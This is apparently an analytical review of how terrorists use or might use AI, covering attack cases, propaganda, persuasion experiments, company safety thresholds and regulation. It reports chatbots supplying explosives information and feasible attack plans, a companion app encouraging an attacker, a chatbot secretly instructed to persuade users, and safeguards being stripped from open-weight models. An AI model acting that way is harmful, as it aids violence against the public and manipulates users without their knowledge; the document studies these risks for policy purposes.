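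Outsiders may know little about how a suspect used AI, as in the case that opens the review. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack out of extremist motives. They alleged that he had used AI in the potential planning but have not released the details. He might have asked for a floor plan, advice on weapons or help writing a manifesto, and these would provide very different degrees of uplift.

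#### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 a serving American special-forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as explosives in the vehicle went off. Seven people suffered minor injuries. According to Breaking Defense, law enforcement described this as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

The chatbot was probably less important than this description suggests. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given the man information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and a soldier with his background had other sources of knowledge. AI may have saved him some searching. It is also doubtful whether he was a terrorist in the usual sense. He left political messages, but the FBI treated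 the case mainly as a suicide.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 fits the definition better. The bomber killed himself and injured four people. In a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the FBI said that records from an AI chat application showed the bomber researching explosives. Such information was online long before chatbots. A chatbot also could not have supplied the materials, and the complaint accused the alleged accomplice of shipping the bomber large quantities of a chemical used in explosives.

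The Palm Springs bomber believed that people should not be born and that life is not worth its suffering. This view is close to negative utilitarianism, which Kallenborn and Ackerman listed among the few ideologies that could justify ending humanity. So at least one person has had something like that motive, access to AI and a willingness to kill, and he attacked one building with a conventional bomb.

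#### The Delhi bombing

The deadliest of these cases is the car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) filed a 7,500-page charge sheet against ten people in May 2026. The NIA says Umar un Nabi, a Kashmiri doctor, was the mastermind and set off the bomb from inside the car, killing himself and 11 others and injuring 29 (The Week, 2026). It links the cell to Ansar Ghazwat-ul-Hind, an offshoot of al-Qaeda's regional branch.

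The alleged user of AI was another man, Jasir Bilal Wani, whom investigators describe as the group's bomb-maker. The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026) reports that he allegedly followed online tutorials and AI-generated answers while experimenting with explosives and rockets. The NIA called this the "democratisation of terror technology", almost the same phrase the UN's experts had used five years earlier.

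Three things make it hard to say what ChatGPT contributed. First, Wani allegedly also used YouTube, and the published accounts don't separate what he learned from each. The videos may have taught him at least as much, given how highly the novices in the Active Site trial rated YouTube. Second, it isn't clear that the AI's advice went into the car bomb at all. Telangana Today's *Delhi Red Fort blast* (2026) says the accused had also made rocket devices and tested them in a forest in Kashmir, and Wani's questions may have been mainly about those. Third, the charge sheet is the prosecution's case, which no court has tested yet.

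If the allegations are true, AI most likely helped the man in the way that former Boko Haram members described, by immediately answering questions about the results of experiments he was running anyway. It is unknown whether he would have failed without it.

| Case | What AI reportedly supplied | Where else he could have got it |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Encouragement | From another person, but not from a search |
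| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Information on explosives | The web and probably his own training |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Information on explosives | The web |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Answers about explosives and rockets during experiments | Partly from online videos, which he also used |

None of these attacks would meet even California's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The Delhi bombing comes closest. It killed or injured 41 people, including the bomber, so it would fall short even if every injury were serious. Boko Haram has carried out much larger attacks, but no one has shown that any specific attack depended on AI.

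### What MI5's director general said

Intelligence services know about plots that never reach a court. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in his annual speech that terrorists wanted to use AI to improve their "reconnaissance and attack methodologies" (Adler, *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, 2026; LADbible, *MI5 Chief warns of growing terror AI threat*, 2026). He mentioned AI-enabled drones as a further development and announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. Farah Pandith, a specialist in extremism, supports the creation of the centre (Council on Foreign Relations, *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, 2026).

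The press slightly overstated the warning. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reported that terrorists were already exploiting AI for attack capabilities, but in the sentence that Adler quotes, they were "seeking" to exploit it. The quote does not show how often, if at all, they got anything useful from AI.

McCallum also raised the possibility of biological weapons. Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* (2026) describes this as a warning about extremists' *potential* use of AI, whereas he said terrorists were already trying to use it for reconnaissance and attack methods. The difference hints that MI5 knew of no AI-assisted biological plot in Britain, since the agency sees secret evidence and its head has no obvious reason to understate a danger when he is launching a centre to assess it. It is only a hint, because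 he might have kept quiet about such a plot to protect an investigation.

### Has anyone used AI to seek a weapon of global reach?

The cases reviewed here involve guns, bombs, a crossbow, a truck and motorcycles, none of which could kill on a global scale. Some of Juelich's interviewees said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, and The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the group once considered them, but its use of AI has remained conventional.

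This is consistent with terrorists' longer record with weapons of mass destruction. Despite much hype, their experiments produced only fairly crude results in the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center. More recent concern is often about poisons. In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, Alexe (2026) discusses how chatbots might help people move from intent to what she calls toxin-level plots. Toxins are not contagious, so even a successful attack of this kind would provide little evidence about the risk of a pandemic.

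Nobody has reported an AI-assisted attempt at anything worse. Hall remarked in 2025 that the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". Whether the absence suggests this depends on how likely such a plot would be to become public.

As a hypothetical example, suppose someone who hasn't yet looked at the record thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such a plot exists. If a real plot would have had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent. If the chance of its becoming public was only 10 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent.

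There are no reports of a terrorist causing a catastrophe with AI, which is good evidence that none has yet done so. A successful attack would very probably become known, because nobody could hide millions of deaths, though investigators might at first mistake a deliberate epidemic for a natural one.

For a plot in its early stages, the chance is much lower. According to accounts that Juelich collected, foreign operatives were training ISWAP commanders to use AI in 2023, and the public learned of it in July 2026. Intelligence services may have known sooner. But ISWAP was a large armed group that many governments and scholars were watching, and dozens of people attended the training. A few people working quietly on a pathogen would be harder to notice, at least until they tried to buy equipment or recruit someone with the right skills. Aum's failed biological attacks of 1990 came to light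 only after its subway attack five years later.

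## Could AI propaganda and deception do damage on a catastrophic scale?

Terrorists have adopted AI most widely for propaganda, and much of the literature that uses the term MUAI is about propaganda and deception rather than weapons. Evgeny Pashentsev, Darya Bazarkina and their colleagues, who have written a large part of this literature, think AI could do catastrophic damage by influencing what people believe and fear.

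### Psychological security and its three levels

Bazarkina and Pashentsev define international psychological security as the protection of international relations from "negative information and psychological influences", including deliberate efforts by states and other groups to destabilise the world for their own advantage. Which influences count as "negative", like what counts as "antisocial", depends on who is judging.

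In the Russian International Affairs Council's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, Pashentsev sorts the threats into three levels:

- At the first level, people deliberately spread a distorted picture of AI. They might claim that robots will soon put everyone out of work, or raise such high hopes that technology shares eventually collapse.
- At the second, people use AI to do some other kind of harm, and the psychological effect is secondary. If terrorists attack civilians with drones, for example, the survivors may panic.
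- At the third, people use AI mainly to influence minds, for instance with deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people.

An attack can rise from the second level to the third. Pashentsev's example is a drone attack that the attackers support with a broad information campaign.

The first level, which doesn't require anyone to use AI, could include sincere warnings. Pashentsev means it to cover only deliberate distortion, but it is hard to prove that someone exaggerated on purpose. An optimist might say that Pashentsev himself distorts the picture when he writes that human-level AI could be "easily converted into a multi-variant weapon of mass destruction".

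His claim about catastrophe rests mostly on the third level. He argues that antisocial groups might eventually control public consciousness, and that a group with reliable psychological control over its enemy would need the other two levels only as support. In 2023 Pashentsev and colleagues conceded that no malicious use of AI had yet been comparable to Hiroshima, but argued for studying the worst cases before they happen. That is a good reason to do the research but not evidence that the worst cases are likely.

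Bazarkina and Pashentsev count terrorists among the actors partly because the technology is getting cheaper and Islamic State was already trying to recruit people with technical skills. They also point out that governments want to keep control of their weapons, whereas a group that wanted to eliminate humanity would not care about control. Terrorists could also exploit existing hostility between countries or religions.

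### From a false message to a catastrophe

Bazarkina and Pashentsev describe two hypothetical ways terrorists could use deception to turn killings into a much larger conflict. In one, terrorists kill people in several countries and then claim responsibility in the name of allied governments, whose partners might respond with force before checking the facts. In the other, terrorists carry out a massacre during unrest and forge messages in which the government or a religious organisation takes credit for it. People who believed the messages might turn on each other or on the state.

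Most of the steps have happened before, though not as part of one plan.

| Step | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| False claims spread after an attack | After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, online investigators wrongly named a student as a suspect |
| A false report causes alarm | In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American share prices briefly fell |
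| False material fuels communal violence | In 2013 an old video from Pakistan, passed off as a local lynching, helped to inflame riots in Muzaffarnagar, India, that killed about 60 people |
| A forged message raises tension between nuclear powers | In 2008 a hoax caller threatened Pakistan's president with war |
| A forgery by terrorists starts a nuclear war | None |

In November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were attacking Mumbai, a hoax caller posed as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Dawn later identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison for the murder of the journalist Daniel Pearl. Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, wrote in her memoir that Mukherjee told her he had not made any threat.

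If Dawn was right, a terrorist has already tried something close to the forged message that these authors fear, using only a telephone. AI could make such an impersonation more convincing and let more people attempt it. But officials can still check with the other side, as Rice did, and they now know that voices can be faked. In a crisis, that knowledge could also lead them to dismiss a genuine reassurance as a deepfake. Bazarkina and Pashentsev worry more generally that people may stop trusting video and audio evidence.

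Loss of trust in institutions is harder to trace to a particular deception. Pashentsev says that manipulation of the public ensured Hitler's victory in Germany's 1933 elections and so led to the Second World War, but "ensured" is too strong. The Nazis won about 44 per cent of the vote that March, after years of mass unemployment, when Hitler was already chancellor and his followers were beating and jailing opponents. Propaganda did contribute to one of the worst catastrophes in history, but it was used by a mass party that then took over a powerful state, and no terrorist group today has a similar party or state behind it.

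### Islamic State's synthetic newsreaders

On 22 March 2024 Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. Days later an AI-generated newsreader in military fatigues celebrated the attack in an online video, the news site Context reported. Borgonovo (2024), in *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts*, traced the video to a supporter who had posted it on one of the group's main chat servers. By 1 May the same user had posted five bulletins, which combined a generated figure, a computer voice and matching lip movements.

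The words came from Islamic State's official statements, but some of the pictures were years old. One, from Mozambique, accompanied news of an operation in Nigeria. The supporter had cropped out captions that showed where and when some of the pictures were taken.

In May a second producer, Khurasan TV, began announcing attacks claimed by Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region. Its first bulletin, in Pashto, reported an attack in Bamiyan that killed three Spanish tourists. According to Afghan Witness' *ISKP*, published in June 2024, the producer made at least eight videos, using newsreaders from a commercial program.

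GNET attributes the Bamiyan bulletin to ISKP itself, while Afghan Witness thinks Khurasan TV was acting independently. Afghan Witness gives better reasons. Khurasan TV had not publicly worked with ISKP's established media outlets, and propaganda channels had not shared its videos widely. However, the investigators could not get into the invitation-only channel where the videos first appeared. The distinction matters because a few enthusiasts with cheap software are weaker evidence of a group's abilities than an official media operation would be. CSIS also cites reports that ISKP has held AI courses for its propagandists since 2023, which suggests some organised interest.

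Some supporters praised the Moscow bulletins, and one asked for an English version. Others objected that Islam forbids images of living beings, or that the voice software had been trained on the voices of unbelievers. The producer blurred the newsreader's face, but this did not satisfy everyone. Afghan Witness expected synthetic newsreaders to be a passing fashion among younger supporters. AI propaganda as a whole, however, did not fade and is now common.

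A synthetic newsreader saves money, and CSIS points out that it also spares a human presenter the risk of being identified. But these bulletins did not depend on deceiving anyone about the main facts, because the attacks were real and most of the first viewers already supported the group. None of these accounts describes anyone who joined Islamic State or panicked because of the bulletins.

### Chatbots as companions and recruiters

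A chatbot can respond to the person using it, unlike a video. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, considered seven kinds of harm that terrorists might do with generative AI and called radicalisation by chatbot "the most difficult problem". He saw the popularity of sex chatbots as a warning. People have often joined violent movements through friends, relatives or a charismatic recruiter. CSIS thinks a chatbot could play a similar role by answering questions, validating grievances and holding someone's attention for a long time.

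*You Talkin’ to Me?* (Allen, 2025) distinguishes chatbots that extremists build to win recruits from ordinary chatbots that draw someone towards violence without anyone intending it. CSIS cites a report that at least one group affiliated with al-Qaeda has offered a guide to radicalising people with chatbots. The companion app that encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail before he went to Windsor Castle is an example of the unintended kind. GNET argues that general-purpose chatbots can shape a person's grievances and intentions even when they work as their developers intended. That would be a serious danger, but it is closer to a malfunction than to malicious use, at least until the user starts planning an attack.

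There is much less evidence that chatbots recruit terrorists than that terrorists ask them for advice. In 2025 Computer Weekly reported Hall's view that the threat level from generative AI was "purely theoretical" without further evidence of its use. Most of the evidence since then has been about planning. Even a long chatbot conversation about violence on a suspect's phone would not show that the chatbot radicalised him, because he may have gone to it for encouragement. CSIS cautions that most socially isolated people never become terrorists.

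### How persuasive is AI?

Experiments can measure how far AI changes people's minds, although researchers test political opinions rather than support for terrorism. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get 14,779 people to act, for example by signing a real petition. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to everyday life. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for their own purposes, and secretly told it to argue with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government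 to everyone.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Argued openly in one conversation | About 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, for the leading models |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Openly urged people to sign a petition | Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another |
| Velez and colleagues, open test | Argued openly in one conversation | 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale |
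| Velez and colleagues, secret test | Slipped arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on the same scale |

The 2025 experiments give some reason for concern. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. A small open-weight model that researchers adapted to be more persuasive did as well as a much larger commercial model from 2024, so a terrorist group would not need a leading company's product. But tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

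The petition results may be more relevant to recruitment, because AI changed behaviour mostly among people who already supported the cause, and recruiters look for sympathisers who have not yet acted. But signing a petition takes a few minutes and carries little risk, so the results do not show that AI could persuade a similar share of sympathisers to kill.

In both sets of experiments, researchers paid people to talk to an AI about politics. Velez and colleagues instead paid people to use a chatbot and let them choose the subjects. The chatbot found a natural opening to mention basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40 per cent of people in the secret test never received the message. Those whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received it more than twice as often as those with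 the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Participants in the secret test also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This was one experiment on one issue, and a company that made its chatbot argue more forcefully might have a larger effect. Velez and colleagues note that even a small effect could matter in a close election. But only someone who controls a popular chatbot could attempt this kind of persuasion, most likely a company or a government. Terrorists would have to attract users to a chatbot of their own.

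CSIS writes that "most propaganda fails" but cites no figures. The secret test helps explain why this is plausible. People have to come across a message and then accept it, and AI mainly makes messages cheaper to produce. Pashentsev cites CounterCloud, an experimental system that wrote disinformation around the clock for less than $400 a month and reportedly produced convincing material 90 per cent of the time. Its creator never released it on the internet, so the experiment could not measure how many people would have found or believed the articles. If terrorists made a hundred times as many videos, their audience would have no more time to watch them, and social media companies would still take them down.

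AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) applies the method to theories about unfolding events, which would include rumours after an attack. But defenders, like propagandists, have to get people to talk to the chatbot, and someone who strongly believes a rumour may not want to discuss it with one.

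### How deception could add to other risks

The experiments are strong evidence that terrorists could not soon gain reliable control over public consciousness. They are much weaker evidence about a forged message in a crisis, which might need to fool only a few officials, or a crowd, for an hour. CSIS points out that terrorists may not need people to believe a fake if it creates enough confusion and outrage.

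Deception could kill 10 million people only by causing or worsening a war, an epidemic or some other disaster. The economic threshold of $10 trillion is also far above the loss caused by the false report of explosions at the White House, which took about $136 billion off leading American shares. Prices recovered within minutes once people learned that the report was untrue. AI deception is therefore a catastrophic risk only insofar as it contributes to other risks.

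AI propaganda could raise the risk of a catastrophe by recruiting more people who are willing to cause one. But most terrorist recruits do not want a catastrophe, so a chatbot could bring in many new members without adding many who do.

Deception could also undermine efforts to control an epidemic. In the earlier example, each patient would otherwise pass the disease to three people. If vaccines and other measures prevent 70 per cent of those infections, the epidemic shrinks, but if false claims about the vaccine reduce the figure to 60 per cent, it grows. A campaign would rarely have such a large effect, but a smaller effect could be enough when each patient infects, on average, just under one other person.

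The gravest possibility is still a forged message between nuclear powers already close to war. A hostile state could probably forge one better than terrorists, because it could time the forgery to match real troop movements and would know more about how the other side checks its messages.

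## Is it a mistake to treat terrorist use of AI as a catastrophic risk?

Many terrorism specialists expect AI to make terrorists somewhat better at what they already do, without enabling them to cause a global catastrophe. In their CSIS brief on the future of terrorism, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian predict change that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If they are right, companies and governments that focus on catastrophic attacks may be preparing for the wrong kind of attack.

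### Why AI may change terrorism only gradually

Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. These weapons are cheap and dependable, and they cause the fear and publicity that most groups want. A new method may not work, and a failure can expose a secret organisation's members or deprive it of a safe haven. Testing the method is also risky, because each test gives the police another chance to notice.

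Terrorists take up new technology, but usually after businesses, armies or the public have shown that it works. Islamic State became known for its skill with social media, which others had invented. In 2023 Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. Byman and Subrahmanian expect terrorists to adopt AI in the same way, using commercial and freely available models instead of building their own.

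Wells made a similar case in 2024. He pointed out that a group also considers whether a technology suits its methods and ideology, how complicated it is and what it costs. He cited a 2023 study of the British far right, which found no serious interest in using AI and many complaints that the models were "woke". He also doubted that cyberattacks would appeal to most terrorists, because they are less of a spectacle than a bombing and a group that wants credit may struggle to prove it was responsible.

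One of Wells's arguments has become less convincing. He thought chatbots made so many mistakes that relying on them could hinder an attack as easily as help it. By spring 2026, GAO's investigators were getting attack plans they judged feasible from four popular chatbots.

Doubters also argue that an attack needs more than information. Advanced operations usually take money, secrecy, experience and people who trust each other, and CSIS argues that AI can't replace these. Many attacks fail because the attackers panic or can't manage the logistics. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI to make less capable attackers modestly better, but don't expect a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks.

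In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, agrees that technical incompetence and poor logistics ruin many attacks, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that better information can overcome both. Each side is partly right, because a chatbot can help someone plan a journey or find a fault in a device but can't stop an accomplice from going to the police.

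A terrorist group could also overcome its limits with a government's help, but state sponsors generally prefer limited attacks that they can deny. CSIS adds that a government such as Iran's might hesitate to give a group advanced AI in case the group developed abilities the government did not want it to have.

### How well do the replies work?

Boko Haram's use of AI is the most obvious evidence against those who doubt the risk. Its commanders were receiving training in AI by 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. According to the notes to Juelich and Field's (2026) podcast *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt*, Boko Haram and other terrorist groups adopted frontier AI faster than most governments did.

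But Byman and Subrahmanian would predict quick adoption of a cheap commercial product. The fighters used chatbots to improve bombs, motorcycles and raids, all familiar methods. Their experience suggests that conventional attacks could get worse sooner than many experts thought, but it is much weaker evidence that terrorists will move on to weapons that could kill millions.

The CSIS brief and Juelich's study came out on the same day in July 2026, so neither could draw on the other. In December, Byman wrote in an editor's note to an article by Juelich that terrorist groups were "eagerly turning to artificial intelligence for far more than propaganda". The note gives more weight to attacks than the July brief did, but it doesn't contradict the prediction of gradual change.

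Another reply is that a catastrophe would need only one unusual attacker, so what typical groups do is almost irrelevant. CSIS largely accepts this and sees a bigger danger in cults, nihilistic individuals and others who want mass death and have no supporters to lose.

That answers the doubters' argument about motives but not their argument about organisation. An unusual attacker still needs money, materials and probably other people, and may be worse than most at keeping a team together. Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and the resources but managed its biological programme badly. The reply would be much stronger if AI let one person do the work of a team. Tests suggest this is already happening in hacking, but the one large laboratory trial gave little sign of it in biology.

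The last reply is that a large enough disaster is worth taking seriously even if it is very unlikely. Byman and Subrahmanian agree, writing that "small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences justify sustained vigilance". Whether the danger exceeds that of ordinary terrorism depends on how small the probability is.

If an attack that kills 10 million people had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the average toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, although nearly every year would have none. Terrorists with guns and explosives kill thousands of people every year, so ordinary terrorism would be the bigger problem. At one in 1,000 a year, the average would be 10,000 deaths, and the catastrophe would probably matter more. Nobody knows the probability well enough to choose between these figures. Extending the two curves that Clauset and Woodard fitted to past attacks gives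 averages of about seven and 500 deaths a year, but the past attacks did not involve contagious weapons.

Multiplying a disaster's probability by its death toll can justify almost any policy if the imagined disaster is large enough. It is more useful to compare how much a particular measure would reduce the risk with the burdens it would impose. If a disaster that would kill 10 million people had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, a measure that reduced that chance by a tenth would save 100 lives a year on average. That might easily justify asking laboratories to identify themselves when they order DNA, but it would be a poor reason to read everyone's private messages.

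### How experts describe the threat

Scholars in critical security studies examine how officials and experts come to treat something as a threat, and which policies this makes easier to defend. In *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security*, Martini analysed two reports that UNICRI and UNCCT published in 2021, a study of how terrorists might use AI and a guide for police and counter-terrorism agencies in South and South-East Asia on using AI against terrorism online.

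Martini finds that the reports make AI-enabled terrorism look inevitable. They first describe AI as an unavoidable part of daily life, then suggest that terrorists will use it sooner or later. This makes it easy to conclude that governments must use AI in response. She argues that this turns the political question of how much surveillance a society should accept into a technical problem for experts. It also leaves little room for other approaches, such as working with communities or addressing the causes of political violence.

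Her best point concerns missing evidence. The reports acknowledged that nobody had found terrorists using AI directly to improve an attack, but warned readers not to conclude that terrorists were uninterested. One said that without evidence, only speculation could ensure adequate preparation. On that reasoning, finding cases and finding none would both be reasons to prepare, so no result could count against the threat.

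The UN bodies also asked experts to rate the likelihood of three fictional news stories on a scale up to five. A bombing by attackers with fake passports scored 3.8, a cyberattack on a government and its vaccine 3.1, and the killing of an activist by a swarm of drones 2.8. Martini objects that such scores make imagined events look like measured ones. She is right that the scores are only opinions. Still, the experts gave the highest score to the attack closest to ordinary terrorism, so they were not simply choosing the most frightening story.

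The critique has limits. How people talk about a threat can't establish whether it is real, and the reports' basic guess, that terrorists would use AI, was correct. The reports also expressed doubts about using AI for counter-terrorism. They called predicting attacks the "Holy Grail" of security forces, but said that predicting what an individual would do was likely to remain of "very limited value".

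Martini criticises the reports for noting that governments may limit most human rights when this is lawful, necessary and proportionate. That is a fair summary of existing international law on rights such as privacy and free expression. The reports' description of human rights concerns as "key challenges that authorities must overcome" is more worrying, because it makes rights sound like obstacles. Martini doesn't show that any government changed its policy because of the reports, nor does she claim that institutions have fully adopted their outlook.

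People who warn about AI and terrorism can answer much of this criticism by saying in advance what would prove them wrong. The Belfer Center's pre-mortem did this with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major attack.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

AI also helps the people trying to stop terrorists. CSIS lists programs that transcribe and translate phone calls, flag unusual purchases or journeys, connect scattered records and track vehicles in drone and satellite images. Terrorists and defenders have long adapted to each other. In the 1970s, for example, the British responded to the Provisional IRA's bombs by developing ways to inspect and disarm them remotely. Defenders also have far more money and staff than any terrorist group. Meta alone says that nearly 40,000 people work on its safety and security.

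These gains are uneven. An intelligence service in a rich country can buy the software and has the data and analysts to use it, while a police force in a poor region may have none of these. A small website can't moderate content the way Meta does.

Surveillance also works better against groups than against individuals. Fifty people planning an attack leave traces when they talk to each other, travel and pay for things, while someone working alone leaves fewer. CSIS expects AI to reinforce the existing trend towards lone attackers, so AI may improve surveillance of networks while making networks less important. A lone attacker who asks a hosted chatbot for help creates a new kind of evidence, but in Palm Springs the FBI described the bomber's chat records only after the bomb had gone off.

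AI may also weaken some existing defences. Social media companies recognise known terrorist videos by their digital fingerprints, which they share through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Wells warned that AI-altered copies might no longer match. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, August 2026) still described this as a weakness. The fingerprints are less reliable but still useful, and companies have other methods, including software that looks for similar content instead of identical files.

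In cybersecurity, a developer can try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers would get a version of the company's most capable model with some safeguards lifted. If open-weight models reach the same level four to seven months later, as AISI's comparison from early 2026 suggests, defenders have roughly that long to find and fix flaws. This may be enough for software that is updated often, but not for systems that take years to be patched.

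Defenders can make less use of a head start in biology than in software. Scientists can work on vaccines and tests before an outbreak, but they don't know which disease will come, and factories and clinics can't make and deliver them as quickly as software can be updated. So AI probably favours defenders where they can update their systems quickly, and attackers where a defence takes months or years to put in place.

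### Capability thresholds and restricted access

Concern about catastrophes has shaped how AI companies decide which models need stronger safeguards. The leading companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons:

- A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it.
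- It reaches the second if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The policy is concerned here with weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

The policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and explicitly does not adopt California's much lower threshold.

For the first threshold, Anthropic plans to keep using filters, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and measures against theft of the model. For the second, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. But it does not promise to meet all of its industry-wide recommendations alone, because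 it argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but it is convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, and every competitor could use it too. The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

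OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says it will not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and that a Critical model requires such safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, the framework classes a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

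GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the rating and the model's release on 3 September, and said the company had significantly strengthened its protections. So even the highest rating did not prevent a release. The thresholds can still be useful as triggers for safeguards, but their usefulness then depends heavily on how well the safeguards work.

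Some companies also vary what a model will do depending on who is using it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos is for organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Verifying users partly makes up for filters' inability to tell a defender from an attacker, but it does little to stop someone in an approved organisation who turns malicious.

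Governments can restrict access too. The United States briefly imposed export controls on the AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Heath knows of no documented case of a government using such controls specifically to keep a model from terrorists.

### DNA orders, European rules and UN meetings

Screening DNA orders is meant to keep attackers from getting the materials they need. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. A group of suppliers has done this voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the United States introduced a framework requiring federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. No worldwide rule requires screening, so a buyer refused by one supplier may find another that doesn't screen. Screening also can't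 stop a chemical attack, or a biological attack that uses no ordered DNA.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over the models themselves. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Of the public bodies that Heath reviewed, only the EU's AI Office had real power of this sort.

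The EU's code of practice for AI developers covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but does not list terrorism as a separate risk. A terrorist's attempt to make a biological weapon with a model's help would come under CBRN, but a chatbot's advice on an ordinary bombing fits none of the code's main categories.

The United Nations has discussed malicious use of AI extensively but done little to regulate it. The UN's counter-terrorism office has published a guide to AI for people who work to prevent violent extremism, including a template for assessing risks. The guide is voluntary and, as Heath notes, puts no obligations on developers. In October 2025 the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) held an event on the spread of AI to malicious groups. Its *Artificial intelligence proliferation* (2025) called the risks beyond autonomous weapons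 "relatively underexplored".

Several meetings followed in 2026. At the review of the UN's counter-terrorism strategy, the United Arab Emirates called for cooperation to prevent extremists from misusing AI, according to Gulf News' *Urges cooperation to stop terrorists exploiting AI and new technologies*. India, the Emirates and the European Union helped organise a related event on AI, where a speaker called the technology "an operational reality", according to an automatic UN transcript. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026) describes a September meeting in New York, where the research organisation FAR.AI brought together UN officials, AI developers and counter-terrorism experts to discuss radicalisation and CBRN weapons. Such meetings can help governments agree on the problem, but none of these imposed any duties.

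### The gap left by open-weight models

Most of these measures depend on a developer that controls access to its model. With open-weight models, they work much less well.

| Measure | What changes with an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Safeguards at capability thresholds | Users can remove safeguards built into the model, and the developer can't monitor private computers |
| Access for approved users only | Anyone can download the model |
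| EU rules | They cover open-weight models with systemic risk, but regulators can't recall copies that people already have |
| Screening of DNA orders | Nothing, because the supplier checks the order and the customer |

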